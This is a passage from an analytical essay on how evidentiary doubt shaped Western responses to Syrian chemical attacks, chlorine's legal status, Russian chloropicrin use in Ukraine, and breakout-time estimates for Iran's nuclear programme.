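Seven weeks after the letter, Ben Rhodes, Obama's deputy national security adviser, said the intelligence agencies now had high confidence that the Assad regime had used chemical weapons, including sarin, on a small scale several times in the past year. They estimated that the attacks had killed 100 to 150 people, in a war that had killed more than 90,000. Rhodes cited laboratory results, descriptions of symptoms, and reports of Syrian officials planning and carrying out attacks.

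The administration still had not established the chain of custody. An American intelligence source quoted by Brookings said the big change was the number of incidents. In the spring, Washington and its allies had at least three samples that tested positive for signs of sarin. By June, Western agencies had at least twice as many, from several battle zones, and the source thought the opposition could not have faked so many.

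This reasoning is sound only if the samples reached the West independently, unlike the reports of Iraq's mobile factories, which nearly all came from one man. If each of six samples has a one-in-five chance of being fake and unconnected groups supplied them, the chance that all six are fake is about 1 in 16,000. If a single network supplied them and faked either all or none, the chance is still one in five. The administration did not publish enough for outsiders to tell which case was closer to the truth. According to Davenport and Horner, Jean Pascal Zanders, another chemical weapons specialist, complained that the American, British and French governments had given almost no details about where their samples came from or what the laboratories had found. Smithson added that Washington had not ruled out the possibility that rebels were trying to incriminate Assad.

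In the White House's *On-the-Record Conference Call by Deputy National Security Advisor for Strategic Communications*, Rhodes gave four examples of the attacks behind the finding: Khan al-Assal in March, Sheikh Maqsood in April, and Qasr Abu Samra and Adra in May. The UN mission later confirmed chemical weapons use only at Khan al-Assal. It investigated Sheikh Maqsood but did not list it among the confirmed cases, and it found the information on the other two insufficient. It also confirmed use at Saraqib, which Rhodes had not mentioned. The finding therefore fell far short of the airtight public case that officials had demanded in April. The Americans could still have been right about the unconfirmed attacks, because they had intercepts and informants that the UN lacked.

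Two of the four attacks Rhodes cited took place after the April letter, so by waiting for corroboration, the administration was in effect partly waiting for more attacks.

Obama responded by increasing aid to the rebels' Supreme Military Council, including what Rhodes called "military support". Rhodes would not say what that support consisted of, though news outlets reported small arms. He said Obama had not decided on a no-fly zone, which would carry "great and open-ended costs" and might not help much on the ground, where the two sides' forces were mixed together among civilians.

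### What doubt explains from April to June

The administration's doubt in April was genuine. On 4 June, the French foreign minister said he had "no doubt" that Assad had used sarin. A separate UN report that day found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used chemical weapons on four occasions in March and April, but could not identify the agents or the culprits. Even in June, then, people without Washington's political interests were still unsure.

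But doubt does not explain why the United States used no force that spring. If doubt had been the only obstacle, a high-confidence finding should have led to an attack, or at least to preparations for one, but it led to aid for the rebels instead. The obstacles to force were already plain in April, when the Los Angeles Times reported that General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, openly opposed a military response and that one Pentagon study estimated it might require as many as 70,000 troops. The newspaper also observed that Obama risked looking as though he wanted an excuse to stay out.

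It is easier to argue that doubt delayed the aid. A government can reasonably accept weaker evidence for a response with a lower cost. By the threshold formula, a strike with a gain of 10, a cost of 8 and a harm of 6 if the accused is innocent requires 87.5 per cent confidence. Aid with a gain of 3, a cost of 0.5 and a harm of 1 requires 37.5 per cent. For Washington, the harm of a mistake was also small, because it already wanted Assad gone and was helping his opponents. By this logic the administration could have sent the aid in April. It may have sent some of it soon after, since Rhodes said that American support had been growing since the April assessment. He also gave another reason for urgency in June, the growing involvement of Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah in the war. Doubt may therefore have delayed the new military aid by several weeks, but the administration's statements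 are not enough to separate its effect from that of the changing war.

### Ghouta

In the early hours of 21 August, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a largely rebel-held belt of suburbs around Damascus. UN inspectors were in the city at the time, preparing to investigate the spring attacks. The White House's *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government's Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013), published on 30 August, put the dead at 1,429, including at least 426 children. The British figure was at least 350. The two figures differ fourfold, but on either one the attack was far bigger than any before it.

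The American case rested on several kinds of evidence. In the three days before the attack, US intelligence detected Syrian chemical weapons personnel working near a site where the regime mixed sarin. Satellites detected rocket launches from government territory about 90 minutes before the first social media report of a chemical attack. Three hospitals received roughly 3,600 patients with matching symptoms in under three hours. American agencies also intercepted communications in which a senior official confirmed that the regime had used chemical weapons and worried about what the UN inspectors might find. The White House described high confidence as the strongest position the agencies could take "short of confirmation".

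The case included no blood or tissue samples from Ghouta. Officials explained in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Syria* (2013) that there had not been time to collect them. The administration still said that the case was clear, although in April, with poorly documented samples, it had said that it could not be sure. These positions are less inconsistent than they look, because the spring attacks were small and had few witnesses, so chemistry was the main way to identify the agent. Ghouta had thousands of witnesses and about a hundred videos, and even the Syrian government accepted that an attack had taken place. The only dispute was over who was responsible, which samples would not have settled.

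Between June and August, the US administration moved from sending aid to planning a strike, although the intelligence agencies used the same label for their confidence both times. The estimated death toll was about ten times higher in August, which raised the gain from punishing the regime, and the attack's visibility made it easier to persuade others. Neither effect depended on the administration becoming much surer that Syria had crossed the line.

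### The British vote and the UN inspectors

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reached its conclusion about Ghouta mainly by elimination: the regime had chemical weapons and a record of using them, the opposition could not have carried out an attack on that scale, and no other explanation was plausible. The committee had earlier judged, with "the highest possible level of certainty", that the regime had used lethal chemical weapons on 14 occasions since 2012. It also had some intelligence pointing to the regime's responsibility for Ghouta, which it called limited but growing. It could find no obvious reason for the regime to escalate while UN inspectors were in Damascus. The Irish Times' *British report on attack is informed speculation* criticised the committee for leaning on precedent and offering no scientific evidence. An argument from elimination can be strong, but this one depended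 heavily on what the committee knew about the rebels, which the public could not check.

In the Commons debate on 29 August, a member asked Cameron why he wanted to act only now, after 14 earlier uses of chemical weapons. He answered that this attack was much larger, and that he suspected Assad had been "testing the boundaries" after the earlier uses met no response (Hansard (2013)). If he was right, caution in the spring helped bring about the August attack, but he conceded that nobody could know Assad's mind.

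The government lost the vote, though its motion would not have authorised an attack. The motion committed the government to waiting for the UN inspectors and holding another vote before any British military action. Labour's amendment, which required "compelling evidence" of the regime's guilt, also failed, by 332 votes to 220, according to The Herald. Writing for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2013), Ian Anthony identified four concerns in the debate. Members found the legal argument muddled, did not see how a strike would deter further attacks, and heard little about what would happen afterwards. Only the fourth, that the government would not wait a few days for the UN's interim findings, was about evidence.

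Those findings could not have settled who was responsible, which was the question that divided people. *Sarin in Syria* (Al-Bab, 2013) explains that the UN team could say whether chemical weapons had been used but, under terms agreed with the Syrian government, could not assign blame. The British government's motion acknowledged this limit (Parallel Parliament, *Syria and the Use of Chemical Weapons*, 2013). The inspectors spent seven and a half hours in the affected suburbs, and a sniper fired on their convoy. On 16 September the United Nations published "clear and convincing evidence" that rockets had delivered sarin. This confirmed an attack that, according to the Joint Intelligence Committee, few people seriously disputed.

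The inspectors had also measured the rockets and the directions from which some of them had come, and others used those measurements to try to work out who had fired them. Human Rights Watch traced two flight paths back to a Republican Guard base more than nine kilometres from the impact sites. In January 2014 the weapons specialists Richard Lloyd and Theodore Postol calculated that the rockets that hit the suburb of Zamalka could fly only about two kilometres. If they were right, those rockets did not come from that base or from the centre of the government territory on the White House map. This cast more doubt on the supposed launch sites than on Assad's responsibility, because other investigators, including Eliot Higgins, argued that government forces held positions within the shorter range. The dispute arose after Obama had put off the strike, so it cannot have influenced his decision.

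### Why the strike did not happen

One reported warning came early enough that it could have affected Obama's decision. Jeffrey Goldberg wrote in *The Atlantic* in 2016 that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, interrupted Obama's daily briefing in the week after the attack to tell him that the evidence of Syria's sarin use was robust but not a "slam dunk", a phrase a former CIA director had used about Iraq's weapons. Clapper may have made Obama more cautious, but his agencies still endorsed a high-confidence assessment that same week.

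The administration's statements that week suggest that doubts about the evidence did not cause the delay. At a White House briefing on 30 August, a reporter asked why Obama had not yet chosen a course of action. An official replied, "What is clear to us is what happened", and said that the president was weighing military options and consulting Congress and other governments. The next day Obama announced that he wanted to strike but would first ask Congress for approval. For the next nine days his administration argued for an attack, which would have been unlikely if it had doubted Assad's guilt.

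The Century Foundation gives a fuller explanation of Obama's hesitation. The Pentagon thought that air strikes could destroy only 25 to 30 per cent of Syria's chemical arsenal. A light strike might let Assad boast of surviving it, while a heavy one might bring down his government and leave the weapons loose in a civil war. Obama was also holding secret nuclear talks with Iran, Assad's ally. Few other governments offered support, and Britain had just dropped out. A Reuters poll on 24 August found 60 per cent of Americans against intervention and 9 per cent in favour. Time's *Obama Admits Public Opposition To Syria Strike (Transcript)* (2013) records him conceding on 6 September that he might not persuade a majority of the public. The House of Representatives looked certain to refuse him approval. On 9 September he postponed the strike to pursue a Russian offer to have Syria give up its chemical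 weapons, and a formal agreement followed five days later.

Nearly all of these are costs of acting or limits on what acting could achieve, and better evidence against Assad would have removed few of them. In the formula's terms, Obama's difficulty was a high K and an uncertain G. He was himself convinced, but other people's doubts may still have held him back a little. Some British members of parliament wanted more proof, and their votes helped to deprive him of an ally, which raised the cost of a strike. In the spring, the administration had doubts of its own, which explain why it was slow to declare that Syria had crossed the line. But when it did so in June, it still chose not to use force.

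## Why did most chlorine attacks draw no military response?

Under the September 2013 deal that replaced a threatened American strike, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and began to give up its declared arsenal, overseen by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention. According to ABC News' *Bashar al-Assad's Deadly Loophole in Syria Deal* (2014), a State Department spokeswoman said in late April 2014 that 86 per cent of the most harmful chemicals had left the country. That month, activists in the town of Kafr Zeita reported that a military helicopter had dropped poison gas, probably chlorine.

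In *Nowhere to Hide* (2019), the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, counted at least 336 chemical attacks in the Syrian war. It attributed about 98 per cent of them to the Assad regime and the rest to Islamic State. About 90 per cent of the attacks came after August 2013. Improvised chlorine munitions accounted for 89 per cent, or about 300 attacks, according to Gizmodo's *More Than 300 Chemical Weapons Attacks in Syria*.

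The researchers reached this total by gathering reports with Syrian and international partners and grading each by the strength of its evidence. They counted those that were at least "credibly substantiated" and set aside another 162. When GPPi updated the count in May 2020, 349 of 519 reports met that standard. The standard is well below the "airtight" proof that the White House had demanded in 2013, so the exact total is uncertain. But even if half the cases were wrong, well over a hundred chlorine attacks would remain. Western governments responded with force to only one, at Douma in April 2018.

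### A legal chemical and an illegal weapon

The convention bans chlorine as a weapon without naming it. Article II, in the OPCW's published text, defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. A toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or law enforcement, and holds types and amounts that fit that purpose. A cylinder of chlorine at a waterworks is therefore legal, but it becomes a chemical weapon once an air force intends to drop it on a village. *When is chlorine a chemical weapon?*, an article on the specialist website The Trench, likewise treats chlorine as a chemical weapon whenever someone releases it to harm people, in war or otherwise.

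The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments must routinely report and what inspectors check. Chlorine is not on any of them. But an unlisted chemical can still be a banned weapon, because the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*.

Chlorine seems to meet the criteria for Schedule 3, which is meant for chemicals that armies have used as weapons and that industry may produce in large amounts. Germany released chlorine at Ypres in 1915. Phosgene, which was also used in the First World War and has industrial uses, is on the list, but chlorine is not. Al Mauroni, who directed a US Air Force centre for the study of unconventional weapons, attributes this to how common chlorine is. He notes in *Not Crossing a Red Line* (2015) that industry uses tens of millions of tons a year,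 for everything from medicines to clean water.

When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, it had to declare any chlorine it already intended to use as a weapon, but not its ordinary industrial chlorine. An inspector could not have told the two apart by looking at the cylinders. The disarmament plan did not require Syria to give up its chlorine, so its army still had a poison gas after surrendering its sarin.

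A chlorine attack violated the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it was less clear what punishment anyone had threatened for it. In Resolution 2118, which endorsed the 2013 deal, the Security Council decided to respond to "any use of chemical weapons by anyone" in Syria with measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which range from diplomatic boycotts to war. As The Century Foundation points out, the Council would still have had to agree on a particular measure, and Russia, Assad's ally, had a veto.

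Only Obama's own threat clearly involved American force, and he had made it first about "a whole bunch of chemical weapons" and then about sarin. After the deal, his administration measured success by how much of the declared stockpile was gone. When the first chlorine reports arrived, the State Department spokeswoman said chlorine was not among the priority chemicals Syria had declared, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Syria use chlorine gas against rebels in Kfar Zeit?*. That was true, but it affected only whether the attack fell under the American threat, not whether it was legal.

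### What Obama said in May 2015

On 14 May 2015, after a summit with Gulf governments at Camp David, a reporter reminded Obama that he had not struck Syria in 2013 and asked whether he would use military force if it was confirmed that Assad had used chemical weapons again.

In *The President's News Conference at Camp David, Maryland*, Obama (2015) said he had been willing to take military action in 2013 but had held back because Assad "gave up his chemical weapons". Asked about the new reports, he said that chlorine "historically, has not been listed as a chemical weapon", but that its use in bombs "can be considered a prohibited use of that particular chemical". He added that his government was working with others to investigate. If it got "the kinds of confirmation that we need", it would again work with other countries and the OPCW, and would "reach out to patrons of Asad, like Russia"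 to stop the attacks.

Critics attacked Obama's remark that chlorine was not listed as a chemical weapon. A commentary in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Chemical Warfare in Syria Continues, Unpunished* called it "pettifoggery", and a campaigner quoted there thought it effectively permitted more chlorine attacks. But chlorine is indeed absent from the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Obama accepted in the same sentence that using it in bombs could be illegal. His claim that Assad had given up his chemical weapons was more doubtful. Under the convention's definition, a barrel bomb filled with chlorine is a chemical weapon, so if the reports were true, Assad still had some.

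When the reporter asked about military force, Obama said that once he had confirmation, he would pursue more diplomacy. In the spring of 2013, officials had said they needed proof before acting and had kept every option open. Two years later Obama still wanted proof, but he no longer suggested that it would lead to a strike. Neither uncertainty about the facts nor chlorine's legal status can have been what kept him from using force. Both may still have been useful to him, because they let him put off saying openly that he would not punish a confirmed attack.

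### The traces that chlorine leaves

Doubts about whether chlorine had been used were reasonable, because chlorine is harder to identify than sarin. It ends up as chloride, an ion that is also in table salt and is left behind by household bleach. The gas soon disperses, and the symptoms it causes, such as burning eyes and difficulty breathing, resemble those caused by other irritants.

An attack on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016 shows how hard these problems can be to overcome. A yellow gas cylinder landed near a cave hospital, and the gas injured 35 people whom investigators could name and dozens more. An OPCW team took twelve samples from the cylinder in October 2024, eight years after the attack, and published its results in January 2026.

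According to OPCW (2026), the rust on the cylinder's neck contained about seven times as much chloride as the rust on its body, as one would expect if chlorine had rushed out of the top. The team also commissioned research that identified a new chemical marker, a compound that forms when chlorine reacts with a common type of paint. Its concentration was 21 times higher near the neck than on the body. The broken brass valve had turned red-brown. In laboratory tests, chlorine gas reproduced that colour within half an hour, but bleach and hydrochloric acid did not.

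The valve was also evidence against the claim that someone had staged the attack. Brass that has reacted with chlorine soon develops a pale crust, but photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack still showed a clean red-brown surface. The cylinder must therefore have released its chlorine recently, and the team knew of no other chlorine attack nearby from which someone could have brought the cylinder.

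One expert calculated from the cylinder's dents that it had hit the ground at about 120 metres per second. Another simulated more than 40,000 drops and found that a helicopter flying above 550 metres could have produced that impact. Twenty-two witnesses had described a helicopter, and the team knew of no case in which opposition groups had flown crewed aircraft.

When chlorine was dropped from the air, it was often harder to prove that the gas had been used than to work out who had used it. In 2014 and early 2015, before Russian aircraft joined the war, the government was the only side with aircraft. Mauroni called the public evidence circumstantial but conceded that the list of probable suspects was "pretty short".

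### Ten years of investigations

The OPCW set up a fact-finding mission in late April 2014. Reports of gas attacks fell sharply from May to July and picked up again in August. The drop suggests that the prospect of an investigation had some deterrent effect. In September the mission announced "compelling confirmation" that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon "systematically and repeatedly" in northern Syria, but its mandate did not allow it to say who was responsible.

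On 6 March 2015 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2209, which condemned the use of chlorine as a weapon in Syria and again threatened Chapter VII measures. Fourteen members, including Russia, voted for it, and Venezuela abstained (United Nations, 2015). Russia's ambassador cited the "unacceptability of the use of chemical weapons by anyone" (UN Security Council, 2015). Ten days later, chlorine hit the towns of Sarmin and Qmenas. By late May, Syrian doctors and rescue workers had recorded 35 alleged chlorine attacks since 16 March, with nine deaths and more than 1,000 injuries.

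In August 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 2235*, which acknowledged that the fact-finding mission had no mandate to name culprits. The resolution created a panel that could, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW. The panel examined nine cases. By October 2016 it had blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for one mustard gas attack, and left the other five cases unresolved.

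Russia had voted for both resolutions, neither of which named a culprit. Once the panel blamed Assad's forces, the Russian deputy foreign minister called sanctions "categorically unacceptable" and questioned the panel's competence. Britain and France drafted a resolution that would have banned helicopter sales to Syria and punished named officials, but Russia and China vetoed it in February 2017. That autumn, Russia vetoed three attempts to extend the panel's mandate, and the panel closed in November.

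The Obama administration's response was also mild. *Syria Blamed for Chlorine Attack* (Davenport, 2016) quotes a White House spokesman who promised to seek accountability through "appropriate diplomatic mechanisms". In January 2017, in its last days in office, the administration imposed sanctions on several senior Syrian officials. By then, a panel that Russia had helped to create had already named the culprit, so the administration was not waiting for more proof.

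In June 2018, OPCW member states voted to create their own attribution team, since no country has a veto at the OPCW. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* links this decision to the Russian veto of the earlier panel. The team looks for "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone was responsible, and cannot make a final finding that a country broke the convention. Its first report, which Al-Bab (2020) excerpts, covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah, including one in which a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through a hospital roof. When the team blamed the Syrian air force for an attack on Saraqib, the Syrian government called the charge "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*.

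The table lists the chlorine attacks that the two international bodies had attributed to Assad's forces by January 2026.

| Place | Date of attack | Date of attribution | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talmenes | April 2014 | August 2016 | 2 years 4 months |
| Sarmin | March 2015 | August 2016 | 1 year 5 months |
| Qmenas | March 2015 | October 2016 | 1 year 7 months |
| Kafr Zeita | October 2016 | January 2026 | 9 years 3 months |
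| Ltamenah | March 2017 | April 2020 | 3 years |
| Saraqib | February 2018 | April 2021 | 3 years 2 months |
| Douma | April 2018 | January 2023 | 4 years 9 months |

Seven attributions amount to about 2 per cent of the chlorine attacks in the GPPi count. Even the quickest took 17 months, and few leaders would order a strike over an attack that long ago. A government that waits for international attribution therefore cannot punish an attack promptly. Governments can act sooner, as the United States, Britain and France did when they struck Syria a week after the Douma attack, almost five years before the OPCW team named a culprit.

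Assad's government caused some of the delay by refusing to let the attribution team into the country. After Assad fled in December 2024, the new government granted full access. In September 2025 it gave the team flight records from Hama airbase, where the team believes the Kafr Zeita helicopter took off. The records do not include the flight, but experts told the team that Syria might well have left a chemical mission out of its official records.

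That explanation resembles the reasoning that misled American analysts on Iraq, who took missing evidence as a sign of concealment. It is less worrying here because the cylinder and the witnesses support the team's case for a helicopter without the records. The evidence for the particular base is weaker.

In May 2026 the OPCW reported that its staff and the Syrian authorities had found chemical weapons that Assad had never declared (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, 2026). By September, inspectors had confirmed that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). In October the Syrian state news agency reported that the government had given the OPCW about 100,000 documents (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical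 program*, 2026). If any of them record orders to use chlorine, they could show how high responsibility went, which studying the cylinders cannot.

### Too small to punish

Chlorine usually kills far fewer people than sarin. The Century Foundation cites a tally from a source friendly to the opposition, which counted around 130 chlorine attacks and about 70 deaths in the two years after the 2013 deal. At Ghouta, less than half a ton of sarin had killed hundreds of people in a few hours.

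Mauroni made the most direct case for restraint in March 2015. He agreed that a chlorine barrel bomb fits the convention's definition of a chemical weapon. But he argued that chlorine had neither helped Assad much nor killed a disproportionate number of civilians, that striking Assad could help Islamic State, and that America's allies did not agree on what to do. He estimated that chemical weapons had caused perhaps 1 per cent of the war's more than 200,000 deaths, and called the way Assad used conventional weapons "the real war crime".

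Death counts probably understate how useful chlorine was to Assad. GPPi found that the regime's chemical attacks were closely linked to its conventional campaigns. Chlorine is heavier than air and sinks into the basements where people shelter from ordinary bombs, so it can force them into the open without killing many of them.

Still, Mauroni's argument makes sense in terms of the threshold formula. Suppose L, the harm of a mistake, is 6 and K, the burden of acting, is 8. If punishing a single chlorine attack gains only 4, the threshold is 1.4, so even certainty would not justify a strike. Judging four such attacks together, as in the earlier example, lowers the threshold to about 0.64.

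Western governments could judge the campaign as a whole from September 2014, when the OPCW's mission called the attacks systematic. But a strike had also become more dangerous. The United States began fighting Islamic State in Syria that month, and Russian aircraft arrived a year later. If K rises from 8 to 18, the threshold for the series is above 1 as well. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it is hard to tell whether Washington overlooked the pattern or saw it and decided that a strike was too dangerous.

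Later governments made stronger threats but still treated chlorine differently. In May 2017 President Emmanuel Macron of France promised reprisals for "any use of chemical weapons". When reports of chlorine attacks multiplied in early 2018, he repeated the threat but said French agencies had not established that anyone had used banned weapons against civilians. The American defence secretary, James Mattis, acknowledged that Syria had repeatedly used chlorine but said he was more concerned about sarin. The legal commentary site Verdict (2018) saw both positions as hedges. Macron could avoid a strike by asking for stronger proof, and Washington could do so by distinguishing between the two gases.

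The United States did not strike Syria over a chlorine attack in May 2019, even after much of the doubt about it had been removed. On 19 May, Syrian forces fired chlorine at rebels in the hills of Latakia province, apparently injuring a handful of people. Two days later, the State Department said it was still gathering information and warned that the United States and its allies would respond "quickly and appropriately" if Assad used chemical weapons. On 26 September, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States had concluded Assad had used them. Pompeo offered the OPCW more money for investigations and said the case was somewhat different because the agent was chlorine.

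The attack's small size and the use of chlorine, both known to Washington since May, explain the limited response better than the four months of inquiry do. The delay may have made a quick strike impossible, but it does not explain why so little followed a firm finding.

### Chloropicrin and tear gas in Ukraine

If chlorine's absence from the schedules had been the main obstacle, one would expect a tougher response to a listed chemical. Russia's war in Ukraine is a rough comparison. Chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War that farmers now use to fumigate soil, is in Schedule 3 of the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*.

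The convention has separate rules for tear gas and other riot control agents. Police may use them, but in Article I (in the copy hosted by the non-profit NTI) states promise not to use them "as a method of warfare". Article II defines a riot control agent as a chemical that is not on any of the treaty's schedules. Chloropicrin is on one, so an army cannot defend it as a kind of tear gas, and using either on a battlefield is illegal.

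At a news conference in Brussels on 24 March 2022, a reporter asked President Biden whether a Russian chemical attack in Ukraine would bring a military response from NATO. Biden said it would bring a response "in kind", and his national security adviser later had to explain that the United States would not use chemical weapons. Biden also said that "the nature of the response would depend on the nature of the use". He was fairly clear about what he forbade but left the punishment almost entirely open.

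On 1 May 2024 the State Department announced that Russia had used chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops and riot control agents as a method of warfare. It judged that the Russians were probably trying to drive soldiers out of fortified positions, much as chlorine drove Syrians out of basements. The United States imposed sanctions on three Russian government bodies and four companies. Russia denied the charge.

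In July 2025 the Dutch and German intelligence services went further and said that Russia's use of chemical agents was widespread and growing. The Dutch defence minister directly linked at least three Ukrainian deaths to their use and called for more sanctions. Ukraine had counted about 9,000 incidents. The European Union had already penalised Russia's chemical defence troops and two military research centres in May, and Britain added further sanctions a few days after the July announcement.

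The public evidence was stronger for tear gas than for chloropicrin. Between November 2024 and June 2025, the OPCW published reports that OPCW laboratories had identified CS, a common tear gas, in samples from the front, though it did not say who had used the gas. Outsiders mostly had to trust Western intelligence about chloropicrin. But the governments that alleged its use expressed no doubt, and none proposed military action.

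Chloropicrin's place on a schedule therefore did not make force more likely. The comparison cannot show that the schedules were irrelevant in Syria, because Russia has nuclear weapons and attacking it would be far more dangerous. With K that large, no finding about a gas that had killed a few soldiers could have justified a strike. Biden had never specified the response he promised, so his administration could present sanctions as that response.

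## Can an estimate of Iran's distance from a bomb serve as a red line?

Inspectors could study a gas attack in Syria after it happened, but a government that wants to stop a rival from building a nuclear weapon has to act before the weapon exists. It therefore needs a measure of how close the rival is. For Iran, the usual measure is breakout time, the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Breakout time is based on things inspectors can count, as was the red line that Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu drew at the United Nations in 2012, which set a limit on Iran's stock of medium-enriched uranium.

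### How to calculate a breakout time

About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to about 90 per cent for a weapon. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to split it into a slightly richer stream and a slightly poorer one. A plant passes the richer stream through many centrifuges in turn and discards a poor residue, known as tails.

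Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). To make P kilograms of product, a plant starts with F kilograms of feed and discards W kilograms of tails. If x is the share of uranium-235 in each, then

F = P × (x_product − x_tails) / (x_feed − x_tails) and W = F − P.

The work required is

SWU = P × V(x_product) + W × V(x_tails) − F × V(x_feed),

where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)). V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture approaches either pure isotope, so the formula measures how much better sorted the uranium is at the end than at the start.

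The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitor nuclear programmes, counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb. At 90 per cent enrichment, that means 27.8 kg of uranium. Making each kilogram from natural uranium, with 0.3 per cent uranium-235 left in the waste, takes about 193 separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment effort, so enough for a bomb takes roughly 5,400 SWU. Making each kilogram from 60 per cent enriched uranium, with 20 per cent left in the waste, takes about 2.2 SWU, so enough for a bomb takes about 60. The table shows how long the enrichment would take at a plant that can do 5,000 SWU a year.

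| Starting enrichment | Tails | Feed for one bomb | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 0.3% | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | 13 months |
| 5% | 1% | 620 kg | 1,070 SWU | 11 weeks |
| 20% | 5% | 157 kg | 260 SWU | 19 days |
| 60% | 20% | 49 kg | 62 SWU | 4.5 days |

Most of the work of enrichment comes early because there is so much uranium-238 to remove. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, while 60 per cent uranium has only two for every three. A country that holds enough 60 per cent uranium for a bomb has already done about 99 per cent of the enrichment work.

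The first row is close to Iran's position under the 2015 nuclear deal, which let it run about 5,000 old-model centrifuges. If each did about 1 SWU a year, they would have needed 13 months to enrich enough natural uranium for a bomb, close to the one-year breakout time that American officials wanted to preserve.

Analysts can reasonably choose other inputs. Noronha (2024), in *Blocking the Breakout*, a paper for the Washington think tank JINSA, counts about 16 kg of 90 per cent uranium as a bomb's worth, which cuts every time in the table by about two-fifths. A plant that started from 60 per cent uranium and stripped its tails down to 0.3 per cent would need less feed but twice the work, and would take nine days. These choices can double or halve the estimate, but they can't turn a week into a year. As long as inspectors can weigh the uranium and count the centrifuges, analysts can estimate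 breakout time fairly reliably.

### What the calculation leaves out

The figure covers only the centrifuges that inspectors know about, and a stock of highly enriched uranium makes even a small hidden plant dangerous. A secret plant a tenth the size of the one in the table would need almost 11 years to make enough for a bomb from natural uranium, but about six weeks from 60 per cent uranium.

The calculation also leaves out weaponisation, which means turning the uranium into metal and building an explosive device. Estimates of how long this would take are much less precise. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran would need "several months". The Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026) puts it at about six months as of early June 2025. The work is also easier to hide,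 and Noronha expects American and Israeli intelligence to know much more about enrichment sites than about laboratories working on a warhead. Iran would then have to fit the warhead to a missile or find another way to deliver it.

Finally, nothing in the formula indicates whether Iran's leaders want a bomb. The clock starts only when they decide to make one.

Two honest analysts can therefore give very different answers from the same facts. Suppose both accept that Iran has 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent and a plant that can do 5,000 SWU a year. Asked how soon Iran could have the material for a bomb, one answers "one week". Asked how soon it could have a nuclear missile, the other allows a week for enrichment, a month to make the metal, six months for the device and six more to fit it to a missile, and answers "more than a year". Either answer is defensible if a minister asks only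 how close Iran is to the bomb.

The estimate that matters depends on the red line. President Obama pledged not to let Iran acquire a nuclear weapon, but Lebovic notes that this pledge left it unclear when the United States would act. Having the material for a bomb would not clearly cross that line. Israel wanted to stop Iran earlier, partly because it lacked the American bombs that could reach deeply buried sites, so it cared more about the one-week figure.

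### What governments said in 2025

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, testified that her agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. She added that Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had not authorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003 (Michigan Public, 2025). In May the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) estimated that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in about a week. The two assessments are compatible because Gabbard was describing what Iran had decided to do, while the DIA was estimating what it could do.

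Israel saw more evidence than the United States did that Iran had decided to build a bomb. In June 2024, American and Israeli officials disclosed that Iran was running computer models useful for designing a nuclear weapon. When Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, Netanyahu said that Iran had recently taken steps to weaponise its uranium and could have a bomb within a year, perhaps within months. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the gap between the American and Israeli assessments to differences in doctrine, tolerance for risk and assumptions.

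The day before the attack, the IAEA's board had declared Iran in breach of its inspection obligations for failing to account for nuclear material and to cooperate with inspectors. The board did not find that Iran was building a bomb. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said during the war that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

President Trump sided with Israel. Asked about Gabbard's testimony on his way home from the G7 summit, he said, "I don't care what she said", and added that he thought Iran was "very close" to having a weapon. A few days later American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. The United States used force although its own intelligence agencies had publicly assessed that Iran was not building a bomb.

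### The dispute over the damage

Trump said the strikes had "completely and fully obliterated" the programme. Within days, Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) of the Associated Press reported that an early DIA assessment put the setback at only a few months. The White House press secretary called the first news report of that assessment "flat-out wrong", according to NPR's *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025). Just Security notes that American and Israeli officials soon gave much more optimistic accounts of the damage. By November, the White House's security strategy described the programme as "significantly degraded".

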